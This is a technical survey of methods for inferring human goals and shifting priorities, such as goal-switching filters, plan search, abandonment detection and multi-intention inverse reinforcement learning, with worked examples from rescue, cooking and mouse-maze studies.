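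| Model | Goal partway along a path | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures are correlations with people's average judgments. In the first experiment, the latest-move rule comes close to the changing-goal model because most paths lead plainly to one place, so almost any method infers the goal correctly. The difference comes from a few clips like the one with the gap. In the third experiment, the changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of mind and so predicts further arbitrary changes. It can't learn that the alien always stops at the same place.

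An adviser needs both kinds of model for the same reason. A medic who goes to the supply room before every treatment has a working goal that serves her final goal. An adviser that treats each trip as a change of goal will keep discarding what it has inferred about her. One trip may not be enough to distinguish a working goal from a new final goal. In the third experiment, people became more confident that a stop was a working goal as they saw more paths through it, but an adviser may see only one path during an emergency.

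The best-fitting value of γ was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, so people assumed much more frequent goal changes when looking back. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking people to look back may itself have encouraged them to think in terms of changes. A value of γ that suits one use of the record of actions may not suit another.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The dots had no goals of their own, so the experiments can't show whether the observers' inferences were right. The researchers also calculated how well each model explained the dots' paths, and in every experiment the model that explained them best was also the one that matched people's judgments. This suggests that people chose sensible assumptions for the paths they saw, though the researchers had drawn those paths to bring out the differences between the models.

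### Mistakes and dead ends

A person with a steady goal may still do things that don't serve it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a cook making soup who picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes back to the soup. A method that can only accept or reject an explanation handles the plate action poorly, while one that uses probabilities can treat it as a small deviation from the goal.

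Mistakes that span many actions are harder to handle because the softmax rule treats each action as a separate choice with its own chance of error. Suppose a rescuer walks 30 steps to a locked door and 30 steps back to fetch the key. She made one mistake, in her plan, but a fixed-goal filter can only explain her steps as dozens of separate errors. A filter that allows the goal to switch can explain them more easily, but also wrongly, as a decision to give up on the room.

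In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person whose mistakes come from limited planning. She searches through a limited and random number of future states, follows the partial plan that looked best, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Because she looks ahead only so far, she will sometimes make mistakes such as walking to a locked door.

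Their algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search*, keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It works as follows:

1. It draws the first guesses from the possible goals.
2. When the person acts, it extends any plan that has run out, using the same short-sighted planner.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted what happened.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the poor ones and copies the good ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or try a new plan from the point where the person departed from the predicted one.

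The method plans only a little way ahead for each guess, so it avoids working out the best action in every possible state. In a maze with locked doors and three gems, it examined about 2,100 states on average. A standard method with softmax errors sampled 250,000 states and still did no better than chance.

One test path shows why it matters where a model places the error. The agent picked up a key, which made the yellow gem look like the likeliest goal, then turned back for a second key that it needed to reach the blue gem. Human observers' guesses shifted to blue, as did those of sequential inverse plan search. A softmax model with extra help still rated yellow likelier, because it assumes random errors, which make it fairly likely that someone will undo their own moves. Across ten paths, judgments from only eight people had a correlation of 0.89 with the search method's results and 0.51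 with the softmax model's.

In another test, the agent wasted its only key on the first of two doors and could never reach the blue gem. The algorithm still concluded that the agent's goal was the blue gem. This is probably the method's most useful property for an adviser, because a person whose plan has just failed is often the one who most needs help with the original goal. An adviser that concludes she never wanted it, or has stopped wanting it, stops helping her reach it.

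The method also worked fairly well on the actions of five human pilot participants. Three quarters of the way through, its top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five.

However, sequential inverse plan search assumes that the final goal never changes. If a rescuer gives up on a room, the method has to model her departure as an odd plan for reaching that room. Combining the method with a switching filter seems like the natural remedy, but her first few steps back may then fit a failed plan and a new goal equally well. Her actions once she has the key would show which explanation is correct.

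*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) partly accounts for changing goals. Its model allows mistakes in plans, in single actions, and in the goal itself. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" may start building "paer", notice, and correct it. The model represents this as a temporary goal that resembles the original one and is later replaced by it. A model with softmax errors inferred from the same blocks that the person was working towards "reap". Human observers recognised "pear" as soon as all the letters were stacked, despite the wrong order.

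This is a switching filter that remembers the original goal, and it gives the adviser a third way to explain a person's actions, besides noise and a lasting change of goal. Its judgments correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in the spelling game. The plain softmax model also matched people well in the spelling game, where a planning mistake took only one or two actions to undo. Modelling plans helps an adviser most when people can take many wrong actions before they notice a mistake.

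### Three destinations in a row

A switching filter needs a value for β, the parameter in the softmax rule that describes how erratic the person is. If that value is wrong, the filter will give each action too much or too little weight as evidence of the goal. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) estimated β and the goal at the same time in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*.

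The researchers simulated a target moving across a grid of 81 by 61 points with obstacles and 45 possible destinations. In one demonstration, the target headed for three of these destinations in succession, with no signal when it switched. The researchers compared four filters, which either assumed a fixed goal or allowed it to change, and either assumed a fixed level of erratic movement or learned that level.

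All four filters found the first destination. The two fixed-goal filters did not react to the first change, and by the third destination they pointed to the opposite side of the map from where the target was going. The two switching filters recovered quickly after each change.

The researchers then ran 500 random trials in which the target chose a new destination every 30 to 100 steps and varied how directly it moved.

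| Filter | Average belief in the true destination | Accuracy in predicting position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed noise | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed goal, learned noise | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed noise | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, learned noise | **0.34** | **0.61** |

Allowing the goal to change accounts for most of the improvement. Learning how erratic the target was helped a switching filter but not a fixed-goal filter, which could not distinguish a new destination from careless walking. In a second demonstration, the target was more erratic than the fixed-noise filter assumed, and that filter's belief swung sharply from one step to the next. An adviser with this fault would keep changing its advice to someone who acted erratically but still had the same goal.

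The average belief in the true destination was 0.34, compared with about 0.02 for a guess among the 45 possible destinations, even though the average includes the steps just after each change. However, these conditions favoured the filters because the simulated targets moved by the softmax rule that the filters assume. A frightened rescuer in smoke may not move that way. The full method took less than two milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, so speed is not an obstacle.

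### Goals missing from the list

Every filter described so far chooses from a list of goals. If a rescuer adopts a goal that isn't on the list, the filter will still divide all the probability among the listed goals, and may give a high probability to whichever one best fits the rescuer's actions. Recent work often keeps this restriction. *WoRD*, from November 2026, assumes that the person is heading for one of a finite set of goals, that the observer knows this set in advance, and that the observer doesn't influence the person. The last assumption fails whenever an adviser gives advice.

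*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of candidate goals change during the task. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements towards the goal it has inferred. A language model proposes what the person might want next, based on a description of the scene and the goals they have completed or rejected. Once the robot has opened the oven, for example, "put food in the oven" becomes a candidate. The system then uses the person's joystick movements to raise or lower the probability of each candidate, as in ordinary inverse planning.

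If the movements match none of the candidates, the robot gives full control back to the person. This is a sensible default for an adviser too, since it avoids helping with the wrong thing. In a study of 12 people doing tabletop tasks, the system reduced the time they spent steering, and they were more satisfied with it than with earlier methods. Proposing goals this way suits tasks that divide into steps that can be named, but it's less clear how it would handle priorities, which change by degree.

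### Predicting what rescuers will do

A rescue is much messier than a maze or a simulated target. Jain and colleagues tried to infer real players' strategies in the early version of the Minecraft mission. Eight players each ran it three times, leaving 18 trajectories after the researchers excluded six incomplete recordings. At each relevant moment, the researchers asked whether the player was being selective, saving the critically injured first, or opportunistic, saving whoever they came across first.

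The researchers compared three ways of answering. The first was a set of hand-written rules that raised the belief in "selective" when the player ignored an ordinary victim and the belief in "opportunistic" when the player treated one on sight. The second was a neural network that received the time, the player's position and the condition of any victim in view, and had to learn which of these inputs mattered. The researchers trained it on simulated rescuers because 18 trajectories were far too few. The third was a group of 50 online workers who watched replays and answered questions at decision points.

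| Method | Triage strategy | Next area visited |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 98.8% | 68.5% |
| Neural network | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Human observers | 65.5% | 58.2% |

The 98.8% figure is weak evidence of how well an adviser would do in a new task, because whoever wrote the rules already knew which two strategies to distinguish and which events set them apart. The rules nearly restate the strategies' definitions, since being selective more or less means passing over ordinary victims. Jain and colleagues present the figure as an upper limit for methods that have to learn from data.

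The second column supports this reading. The rules included the altered floor plan and a preference for unvisited places, but nobody could write down exactly what makes a rescuer choose one area over another. With less knowledge built in, the rules' advantage over the network fell from 28 percentage points to under two.

The human figures need more caution because the workers answered at ten selected decision points per trajectory, while the two programs answered at all the relevant ones. The workers may therefore have faced harder or easier questions. Still, their 65.5% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two strategies. Even with the replay and a map in front of them, they were much worse at reading a rescuer's priorities than the close agreement between other human observers and the maze models might suggest.

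## Deciding which past actions still matter after a change

When a person changes goals, only some of what they have already done is useful for the new one. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason laying bricks with help from a robot that mixes cement and brings sand, water and buckets. When it starts to rain, the crew moves indoors to put up drywall. The water is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar would be a waste. The site is too loud for the mason to explain the change, so the robot has to work out the new job from what he reaches for next.

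The robot's record of the mason's earlier actions is now partly misleading. If the robot keeps the whole record, the bricklaying counts as evidence against the mason's new goal. If it discards everything, it also loses any useful information about the new job. A switching filter gives all the old evidence a little less weight, regardless of which actions still fit. Ghose and colleagues at Yale University built an algorithm that separates the actions that still fit from those that don't.

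### Three recipes that share steps

They tested it on cooking, where recipes overlap. A small made-up case shows the problem.

| Step | Smoothie | Parfait | Oatmeal | Recipes served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch berries | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Fetch yogurt | yes | yes | | 2 |
| Fetch a glass | yes | yes | | 2 |
| Fetch oats | | yes | yes | 2 |
| Switch on the blender | yes | | | 1 |
| Layer the glass | | yes | | 1 |
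| Boil water | | | yes | 1 |

Suppose a cook fetches yogurt, switches on the blender and then fetches oats. No recipe includes all three steps, so she has probably changed her mind. The three recipes start out equally likely and, as in the corridor example, each step is four times as likely under a recipe that includes it as under one that doesn't. Which recipe the robot should believe she is making now depends on which steps it counts.

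| Steps counted | Smoothie | Parfait | Oatmeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, fixed goal | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Oats only | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| All three, switching filter with a 5% chance of change | 40% | 44% | 17% |
| Yogurt and oats | 17% | 67% | 17% |

Keeping all the past actions as evidence leaves the smoothie and the parfait equally likely, while discarding them all leaves the parfait and the oatmeal equally likely. The switching filter barely favours the parfait. Only the method in the last row clearly favours it, because it ignores the blender and keeps the yogurt. This helps only if the cook has given up the smoothie. If she plans to blend the oats into it, the robot has ignored the blender, its best evidence of what she is making.

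### Sorting the old actions

The robot starts with a *goal bank*, which lists every goal the person might have, and a *policy bank*, which holds many but not all of the ways to reach each goal. As the task goes on, it keeps a few candidate sequences (three in the experiments), each a subset of the person's past actions that could all belong to one goal.

Whenever the cook acts, the robot adds the new action to every candidate and checks the result against the policy bank. A candidate fits if some known way of making a recipe includes all its actions, in any order. The robot assumes the goal is unchanged until no candidate fits, and then it declares a goal shift. In the small case, "yogurt, blender" fits the smoothie, but with the oats added it fits no recipe.

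The robot then looks for earlier actions worth keeping. Checking every subset of past actions soon becomes impractical, since 20 actions have more than a million subsets. So the algorithm ranks the actions by *generality*, meaning how commonly they appear across the goals, and drops the least general ones first. It drops the blender before the yogurt because the blender is used in only one recipe and the yogurt in two. The remaining sequence, "yogurt, oats", fits the parfait and becomes a new candidate.

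Ranking actions by generality makes sense because a step that many recipes share is more likely to be part of the new one. But it also biases the robot towards recipes that resemble the old one. If the cook wants oatmeal, the algorithm will favour the parfait until she boils water. No recipe includes yogurt, oats and boiling water, so the algorithm then searches again, drops the yogurt and identifies oatmeal one step late. The ranking also ignores when each action happened. An action just before the robot detected the change is more likely to belong to the new goal than one from the start of the task, so a ranking that used both generality and recency might do better.

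### Leaving the telling step to the person

The robot also has to choose its own next action while it is unsure of the cook's goal. It scores each action by the number of still-possible goals the action helps with. After the cook has fetched yogurt, the smoothie and the parfait are both possible. Fetching berries or a glass scores 2, switching on the blender or fetching oats scores 1, and boiling water scores 0. The robot picks a high-scoring action, such as fetching the berries.

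This choice also leaves the cook with fewer shared steps. Her next action is then more likely to be what Ghose and colleagues call a *differentiating action*, which distinguishes between the possible goals because it serves only a few of them.

*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines *worst-case distinctiveness*, a standard measure of how long a goal can stay hidden, as the maximum number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. In an example from *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), an agent can move up four times without revealing its goal. The smoothie and the parfait share three steps, so a cook working alone can take three actions that fit both. If a robot fetches the berries between her actions, she can take only two.

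The robot plans by building a tree of possible futures for each candidate sequence, looking three actions ahead and considering only the five most likely actions at each point. It adds up the scores of its own actions and leaves out the person's, because counting hers would steer her towards shared steps that reveal little. An action that looks useful under several candidates gets points from each, so the robot tends to choose actions that help no matter which candidate is right. It carries out the first action of the best branch and plans again after the person responds. Each decision took two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card.

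Research on *active goal recognition* studies observers that act to find out someone's goal. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, pointed out that gathering information takes time the observer could spend on its other tasks, so it has to balance the two. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer sees only part of what is going on and must act to learn more. In the kitchen, the trade-off between gathering information and doing other tasks is mild, because fetching the berries both helps the cook and narrows down her goal.

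### Thirty recipes and one change of mind

Ghose and colleagues ran the algorithm on 30 recipes for pasta, stews, salads, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. A simulated cook could start any recipe and switch to any other, which gives 870 pairs, and the researchers averaged the results over three trials. They tested one kind of cook that never switched recipes, one that switched once at a random moment and made no mistakes, and one that switched once but had a 10% chance of a mistake at every step.

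The researchers compared the algorithm with three others. Recursive Bayesian filtering allows for goal changes but relies on passive observation. Critical Decision Points, an earlier method from the same group, and Information Gain Maximization both choose actions that help reveal the person's goal, but they assume the goal is fixed.

When the cook switched recipes, the new algorithm identified the new recipe sooner than the other methods and was right on a larger share of the steps. It also made its last wrong guess earlier, which is a more reliable sign of recovery than an early correct guess, since any method can guess right by luck and then be wrong again. When the cook never switched, the new algorithm and the Bayesian filter both settled on the right recipe around the middle of the task, earlier than the other two methods.

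With perfect help, a combined task of two recipes took an average of 28.7 steps. A robot whose every action was useless could have doubled that. The new algorithm added few extra steps with any of the three kinds of cook.

The new method beat a filter that allows for goal changes and two active methods that don't, so sorting the history and drawing out the goal probably both help. The comparison doesn't separate their effects cleanly, because the Bayesian filter also chose its actions by a different rule, picking whatever most resembled the person's latest action. The conditions were also favourable, since every simulated cook followed recipes in the robot's goal bank and none changed recipes twice or went back to the first.

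The test with a physical robot is much weaker evidence. One of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The robot running the new algorithm soon detected the change and helped by fetching oatmeal and adding fruit. With the Bayesian filter, it struggled to update its estimate of the goal until the final step. The test covered only one scenario, and the cook knew the system and said each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it by sight.

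### Noticing what a person has stopped doing

The Yale algorithm detects a dropped goal when a new action contradicts it, but people often drop a goal without doing anything that contradicts it. For example, a medic with two half-treated patients may stop returning to one of them. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) called detecting this kind of abandonment an open problem and proposed a solution. Their patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), describes the solution in detail. The application concerns software that monitors the commands of someone operating a system such as a chemical plant.

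Such software keeps a list of pending actions, which are the possible next steps of every plan the person seems to have started. If it never removes a plan, the list fills up with steps the person no longer intends to take. Earlier systems avoided this by considering only the current goal, by assuming that people always return to an interrupted goal, or by relying on people to say when they had given up on one. Considering every combination of goals the person might just have dropped takes a lot of computation, because ten open goals allow 1,024 combinations after each action.

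Geib and Goldman instead calculate how likely the person's neglect of a goal would be if they still had it. If *n* actions are pending at step *i* and *m* of them serve goal *g*, the probability that none of the actions from step *s* to step *t* serves *g* is

$$\prod_{i=s}^{t}\left(1-\frac{m_i}{n_i}\right)$$

When this probability falls below a threshold that the user sets, the software treats the goal as abandoned and removes its pending actions. With a threshold of 5%, that takes five actions in a row that don't serve the goal if one of two pending actions serves it, but 29 if only one in ten does. Software advising a medic with many open tasks would therefore be slow to detect that she had dropped one.

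With few open tasks, the method might react too fast. The example treats every pending action as equally likely, as if the medic moved between her two patients at random. She will probably do several things for one patient before going back to the other, so five actions in a row for the same patient may not mean her goals have changed. Geib and Goldman say that their method doesn't depend on this assumption, but replacing it requires knowing how people divide their time between tasks.

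Their method allows for several goals at once, whereas Ghose and colleagues assume that the person has one goal at a time. Ghose and colleagues' algorithm would misclassify a cook making a smoothie and oatmeal side by side as someone who keeps changing her goal. Triage is more like this example than like the kitchen tasks in the experiments, so an adviser there would need to watch for neglected goals as well as contradicted ones.

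### Where a rescue differs from the kitchen

The assumption of a fixed goal bank is probably the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. A follow-up paper, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), drops it. Its system, BALI, has a language model propose candidate goals, as Fu and colleagues did, and keeps those that fit the person's actions and stated preferences.

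Both banks reduced BALI's mistakes. Without asking any questions, it made 4.90 mistakes per meal with neither bank, 1.92 with a list of the 30 possible recipes, and 0.12 when also given many ways of making each one. Other methods without a list made 11 to 13. But the simulated cooks never changed their goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether BALI could recover from such a change. With a real robot, it needed 12 to 14 seconds per step, nearly as long as it takes to treat a critical victim in the Minecraft mission.

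The Yale algorithm also assumes that nobody repeats an action. This works for fetching ingredients, since berries already on the counter don't need fetching again, but it works less well for a rescue, where medics recheck a pulse and searchers open door after door. If the robot checks a patient's pulse, the medic may still check it herself. So even when the robot takes over the steps that several goals share, her next action may not reveal which goal she has.

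Strict turn-taking matters for a similar reason. It guarantees the robot a chance to take shared steps before the person does, but it also forces the robot to act just after the person's goal shifts, when it has the least information about the new goal. A real adviser could wait for the person to act again or ask what they want. An adviser that only makes recommendations can't take steps itself, although it might handle routine work such as ordering supplies and leave the decisions that reveal a goal to the person.

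The rule can detect a shift too late or declare one that never happened. Suppose the cook switches on the blender, decides to make a parfait, and fetches a glass. Her actions still fit a smoothie, so the robot may tip the berries into the blender. If she picks up one wrong item, her actions may stop fitting any recipe, and the robot will declare a shift even though her goal hasn't changed. The simulated cooks who made mistakes took about 14 actions per task, so they made one or two errors each, and the algorithm still did better than the others. A wrong declaration in a kitchen wastes a step or two, but in a rescue it could send someone to the wrong room.

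Some shifts never trigger the rule. If a medic starts to put her own safety ahead of speed, she may treat the same patients in the same ways and change only the order. The algorithm accepts the steps of a plan in any order, so everything she does will still fit the original plan.

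## Estimating how priorities among several objectives change

A medic who starts to put her own safety ahead of speed may still have the same goals, so an adviser that only picks her goals from a list would miss the change. The adviser needs to estimate how much weight she gives each objective and detect when those weights change.

The usual way to represent priorities is a reward function that adds up several objectives:

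$$R(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,f_k(s,a)$$

Each *feature* *f* measures what an action does for one objective, such as avoiding injury or saving time. Its *weight* *w* is how much that objective matters to the person. When the person's priorities shift, only the weights change.

### Changes that leave the best choice alone

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a search mission with two objectives, protecting health and saving time. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and at each one an adviser recommends whether to take an armoured robot for protection. In their simulation, deploying the robot takes 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it reduces health by 10 units. The person gives health a weight of *w* and time a weight of 1 − *w*.

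If the chance of a threat is *p*, going in alone has an expected penalty of 10*wp*, and using the robot has a penalty of 10(1 − *w*). The robot is therefore worth using if *w* is greater than 1/(1 + *p*).

| Chance of a threat | Weight on health above which the robot is worth using |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.53 |

Suppose a searcher raises her weight on health from 0.6 to 0.75. Her best choice changes only at sites where the chance of a threat is between 33% and 67%. In the simulation, a drone scans each site first, and its readings tend to fall near 10% or 90%, so this shift would seldom affect her choices. A rise from 0.1 to 0.45 would never affect them, because when the weight on health is below 0.5, using the robot isn't worth the time even if a threat is certain.

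As with two goals that share a route, missing such a change does no harm until the best choices under the old and new priorities differ. If she reaches a part of town where most sites have a 50% chance of a threat, the adviser's recommendations will immediately be wrong, and her earlier behaviour could not have revealed the change.

This probably explains why, in Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a mismatch between the adviser's weights and the simulated person's reduced trust only when threats were common. When threats are rare, most readings are near 10%, and everyone with a weight below 0.91 should go in alone.

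These limits are sharp only for someone who always makes the best choice. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the searcher at a 90% site uses the robot 80% of the time if her weight is 0.6 and 99% of the time if it is 0.75. An adviser could detect the difference after enough sites, but only because she lapses less often at the higher weight, and only if softmax describes her lapses well.

### One reward for the whole record

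*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. When the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, IRL estimates the weights. Like inverse planning, it calculates how likely a softmax chooser would be to act as the person did. It starts from a guess at the weights and adjusts them until no change makes the observed behaviour more likely, whereas inverse planning compares a list of possible goals.

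Standard IRL assumes that one set of weights explains all of a person's choices. If the weights changed partway through, the estimate is a compromise between the old and new ones. Suppose the searcher visits many sites, each with a 50% chance of a threat, and her weight on health is 0.6 for the first half of them and 0.9 for the second. She uses the robot at 27% of the sites in the first half and 97% in the second, or 62% overall. The single weight that best fits these choices is 0.70. An adviser using it would recommend the robot only where the chance of a threat is above 43%, although she now wants it wherever the chance is above 11%.

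Some methods for inferring several intentions can't track how priorities change within a recording. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts recordings into groups with different rewards, but assigns each recording a single reward throughout. It can therefore separate cautious searchers from hasty ones, but can't detect when a hasty searcher became cautious.

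### Rewards that switch and rewards that drift

One way to let the reward change is to divide the record into segments. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the agent has one of a few intentions at any time, each with its own reward function, and switches between them according to a Markov chain. Its method, HIQL, is similar to the switching filter, but it must also learn each intention's reward function.

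A Markov chain does not account for history, so it poorly describes someone who gives up on a floor after the fourth blocked hallway. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) presents SWIRL, a method that lets recent history affect both the reward and the chance of switching. SWIRL treats each sequence of recent places as a separate state, so the computation required grows quickly as the sequences get longer. A maze with 127 places has 16,129 ordered pairs and more than two million sequences of three.

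Priorities can also change gradually. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* represents the reward as a weighted combination of "goal maps", each showing how rewarding every place is, and lets the weights vary over time. Varying weights represent priorities better than a set of separate intentions does, because a searcher can care slightly more about safety without adopting a new goal. But they are a poor fit if people switch abruptly. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, developed one framework for both gradual and abrupt changes. They used it to find a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and to follow slower changes in mice learning a maze.

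A simple way to follow drift as it happens is to move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new piece of evidence. This fraction is the *step size*. Suppose each site gives a noisy reading of the searcher's weight, and her weight changes after she has visited 100 sites.

| How the adviser updates | Further sites needed to move halfway to the new weight | Remaining noise, as a share of the noise in one reading |
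|---|---|---|
| Average of all sites so far | 100 | 10% when the weight changes |
| Constant step size of 0.1 | 7 | 23% |
| Constant step size of 0.5 | 1 | 58% |

The average responds less to new data with every site, while a constant step size keeps the estimate responsive but prevents it from settling. A switching filter has the same trade-off between responsiveness and stability.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses how a more elaborate algorithm with a constant step size tracks a reward that jumps at random. If the jump rate is much smaller than the step size, the algorithm in effect faces a fixed reward. If the two are comparable, it follows the jumps. If the jump rate is much larger, it recovers only an average of the rewards, weighted by how often each applies. An adviser in this last case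 would serve a blend of priorities that the person never held. The algorithm infers rewards from how other learning algorithms adjust their settings, with radar as the main motivation, so the analysis doesn't show how well the approach works on people.

### Learning from history when a switch is coming

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of everything so far from one step to the next. Its method, PRISM, must estimate both what each intention rewards and which steps belong to it, and each estimate depends on the other. PRISM uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for this kind of problem, starting with random guesses and then alternating between two operations.

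1. In the expectation step, it estimates the intention behind every action. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the network's probability for each intention with how likely the action is under that intention's reward. Suppose the network gives a thirsty mouse a 70% chance of seeking water and a 30% chance of heading home. If the mouse's next turn has a probability of 0.1 under "water" and 0.8 under "home", the estimates become 23% and 77%.
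2. In the maximisation step, it trains the network to produce these estimates from the history. It also solves for each reward function again, counting every action in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that intention.

The percentages are estimates of how likely each intention is. They aren't weights on objectives, so 23% and 77% doesn't mean the mouse wants a bit of both.

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that heads for one corner of a five-by-five grid. Each time the agent runs into a barrier, a hidden frustration counter goes up by one and the chance that it abandons its goal rises by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, with HIQL close behind. It also recovered the "abandon" reward more accurately, with an average error of 5.6 in the value of states, against 6.1 for HIQL and 6.7 for a method with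 one fixed reward. But the fixed-reward method did best for the original goal, with an error of 2.1 against PRISM's 2.4.

The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 places. A mouse could get water at one place, at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers cut the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, fitted three intentions, and interpreted them as seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out sequences, PRISM's average log-likelihood per action was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73, which correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the action the mouse took.

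The third dataset, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The researchers reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM separated the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. These are phases of a movement, so they are closer to working goals than to priorities.

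| Number of intentions | Mouse maze, held-out log-likelihood | Robot arm, held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Scores in both datasets improve clearly with two intentions instead of one, which supports the idea that a single reward is not enough. But the scores keep rising as more intentions are added, so we can't tell from them how many there are. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice, partly to allow comparison with SWIRL, and four for the robot arm, because adding more produced fragments they couldn't name.

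The scores may also partly measure how well PRISM explains an action after the fact. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the network can give more weight to whichever intention makes that action likely. Having more intentions gives it more options, so PRISM's lead over SWIRL may be smaller than it looks.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

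All these methods face an *identification problem*, which is that behaviour doesn't determine the reward behind it. If a medic walks from A to B, she may want to be at B or want to get away from A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for all the rewards that fit a softmax chooser:

$$r_t(s,a)=\log \pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

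Here π is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, γ is how much she values the next step relative to this one, and *s′* is the state that follows. The function ν can be anything, as long as it is zero at the end. In effect, it subtracts an amount from her reward when she enters a state and adds it back one step later, so it changes the rewards without changing which actions are worth taking. Since ν can be different at every step, the behavior of a person with steady priorities is also consistent with priorities that change constantly.

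Shehab and colleagues choose whichever of these explanations has the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and finds the longest final stretch that one unchanging reward can explain. It marks a switch at the start of that stretch, then repeats the process on the earlier part of the record. They prove that no explanation of the behaviour has fewer switches than the one the algorithm finds.

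They tested the method on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid, with 50 time steps and five switches at random times. The table shows how well the intervals the method found agreed with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average score from guessing.

| Data | Agreement with the true intervals | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities of every action | 1.00 | 5.0 |
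| 8 million runs | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4 million runs | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1 million runs | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 runs | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm misses switches because an explanation with fewer switches then fits within the margin of error. It also needs all the runs to follow the same schedule of rewards. It might therefore suit a shift that nearly everyone makes at the same moment, such as the one at minute 5 of the rescue mission, but it wouldn't work for one medic who changes her mind once.

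The same researchers also tried to recover the objectives and their weights together, by looking for the smallest set of features that could explain the behaviour. The recovered rewards worked well in grids with new obstacles, where they predicted behaviour better than a fixed reward or goal maps with drifting weights. But many different sets of features fit equally well, so the researchers had to align theirs with the true ones before they could compare the weights. This isn't possible with a real person, whose true features are unknown. An adviser can avoid this problem by fixing the list of objectives in advance, but the list may then omit one that matters.

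Even with fixed objectives, a changed belief can look exactly like a changed priority. In the search mission, the robot is worth using if *p* × *w*/(1 − *w*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the searcher's estimate of the chance of a threat and *w* is her weight on health. The result is 1.2 for a searcher with a *p* of 0.8 and a *w* of 0.6, and also for one with a *p* of 0.4 and a *w* of 0.75. If a searcher starts using the robot more often, she may care twice as much about her health relative to time, or she may think the sites are twice as dangerous.

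This is the difference between the "priorities" and "beliefs only" rows in the example of the medic who turned back, and her choices at these sites can't show which row applies. The drone's reading helps if she accepts it, because the adviser then knows her belief and only has to estimate the weight. An adviser should therefore rely more on choices where it knows what the person believed about the risks.

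### People who are still learning the task

People new to a task change their behaviour as they learn what works, even if their goal stays the same. Players in the rescue mission who worked out what the detector's beeps meant would have started skipping some rooms, and an adviser might mistake this for a change in priorities.

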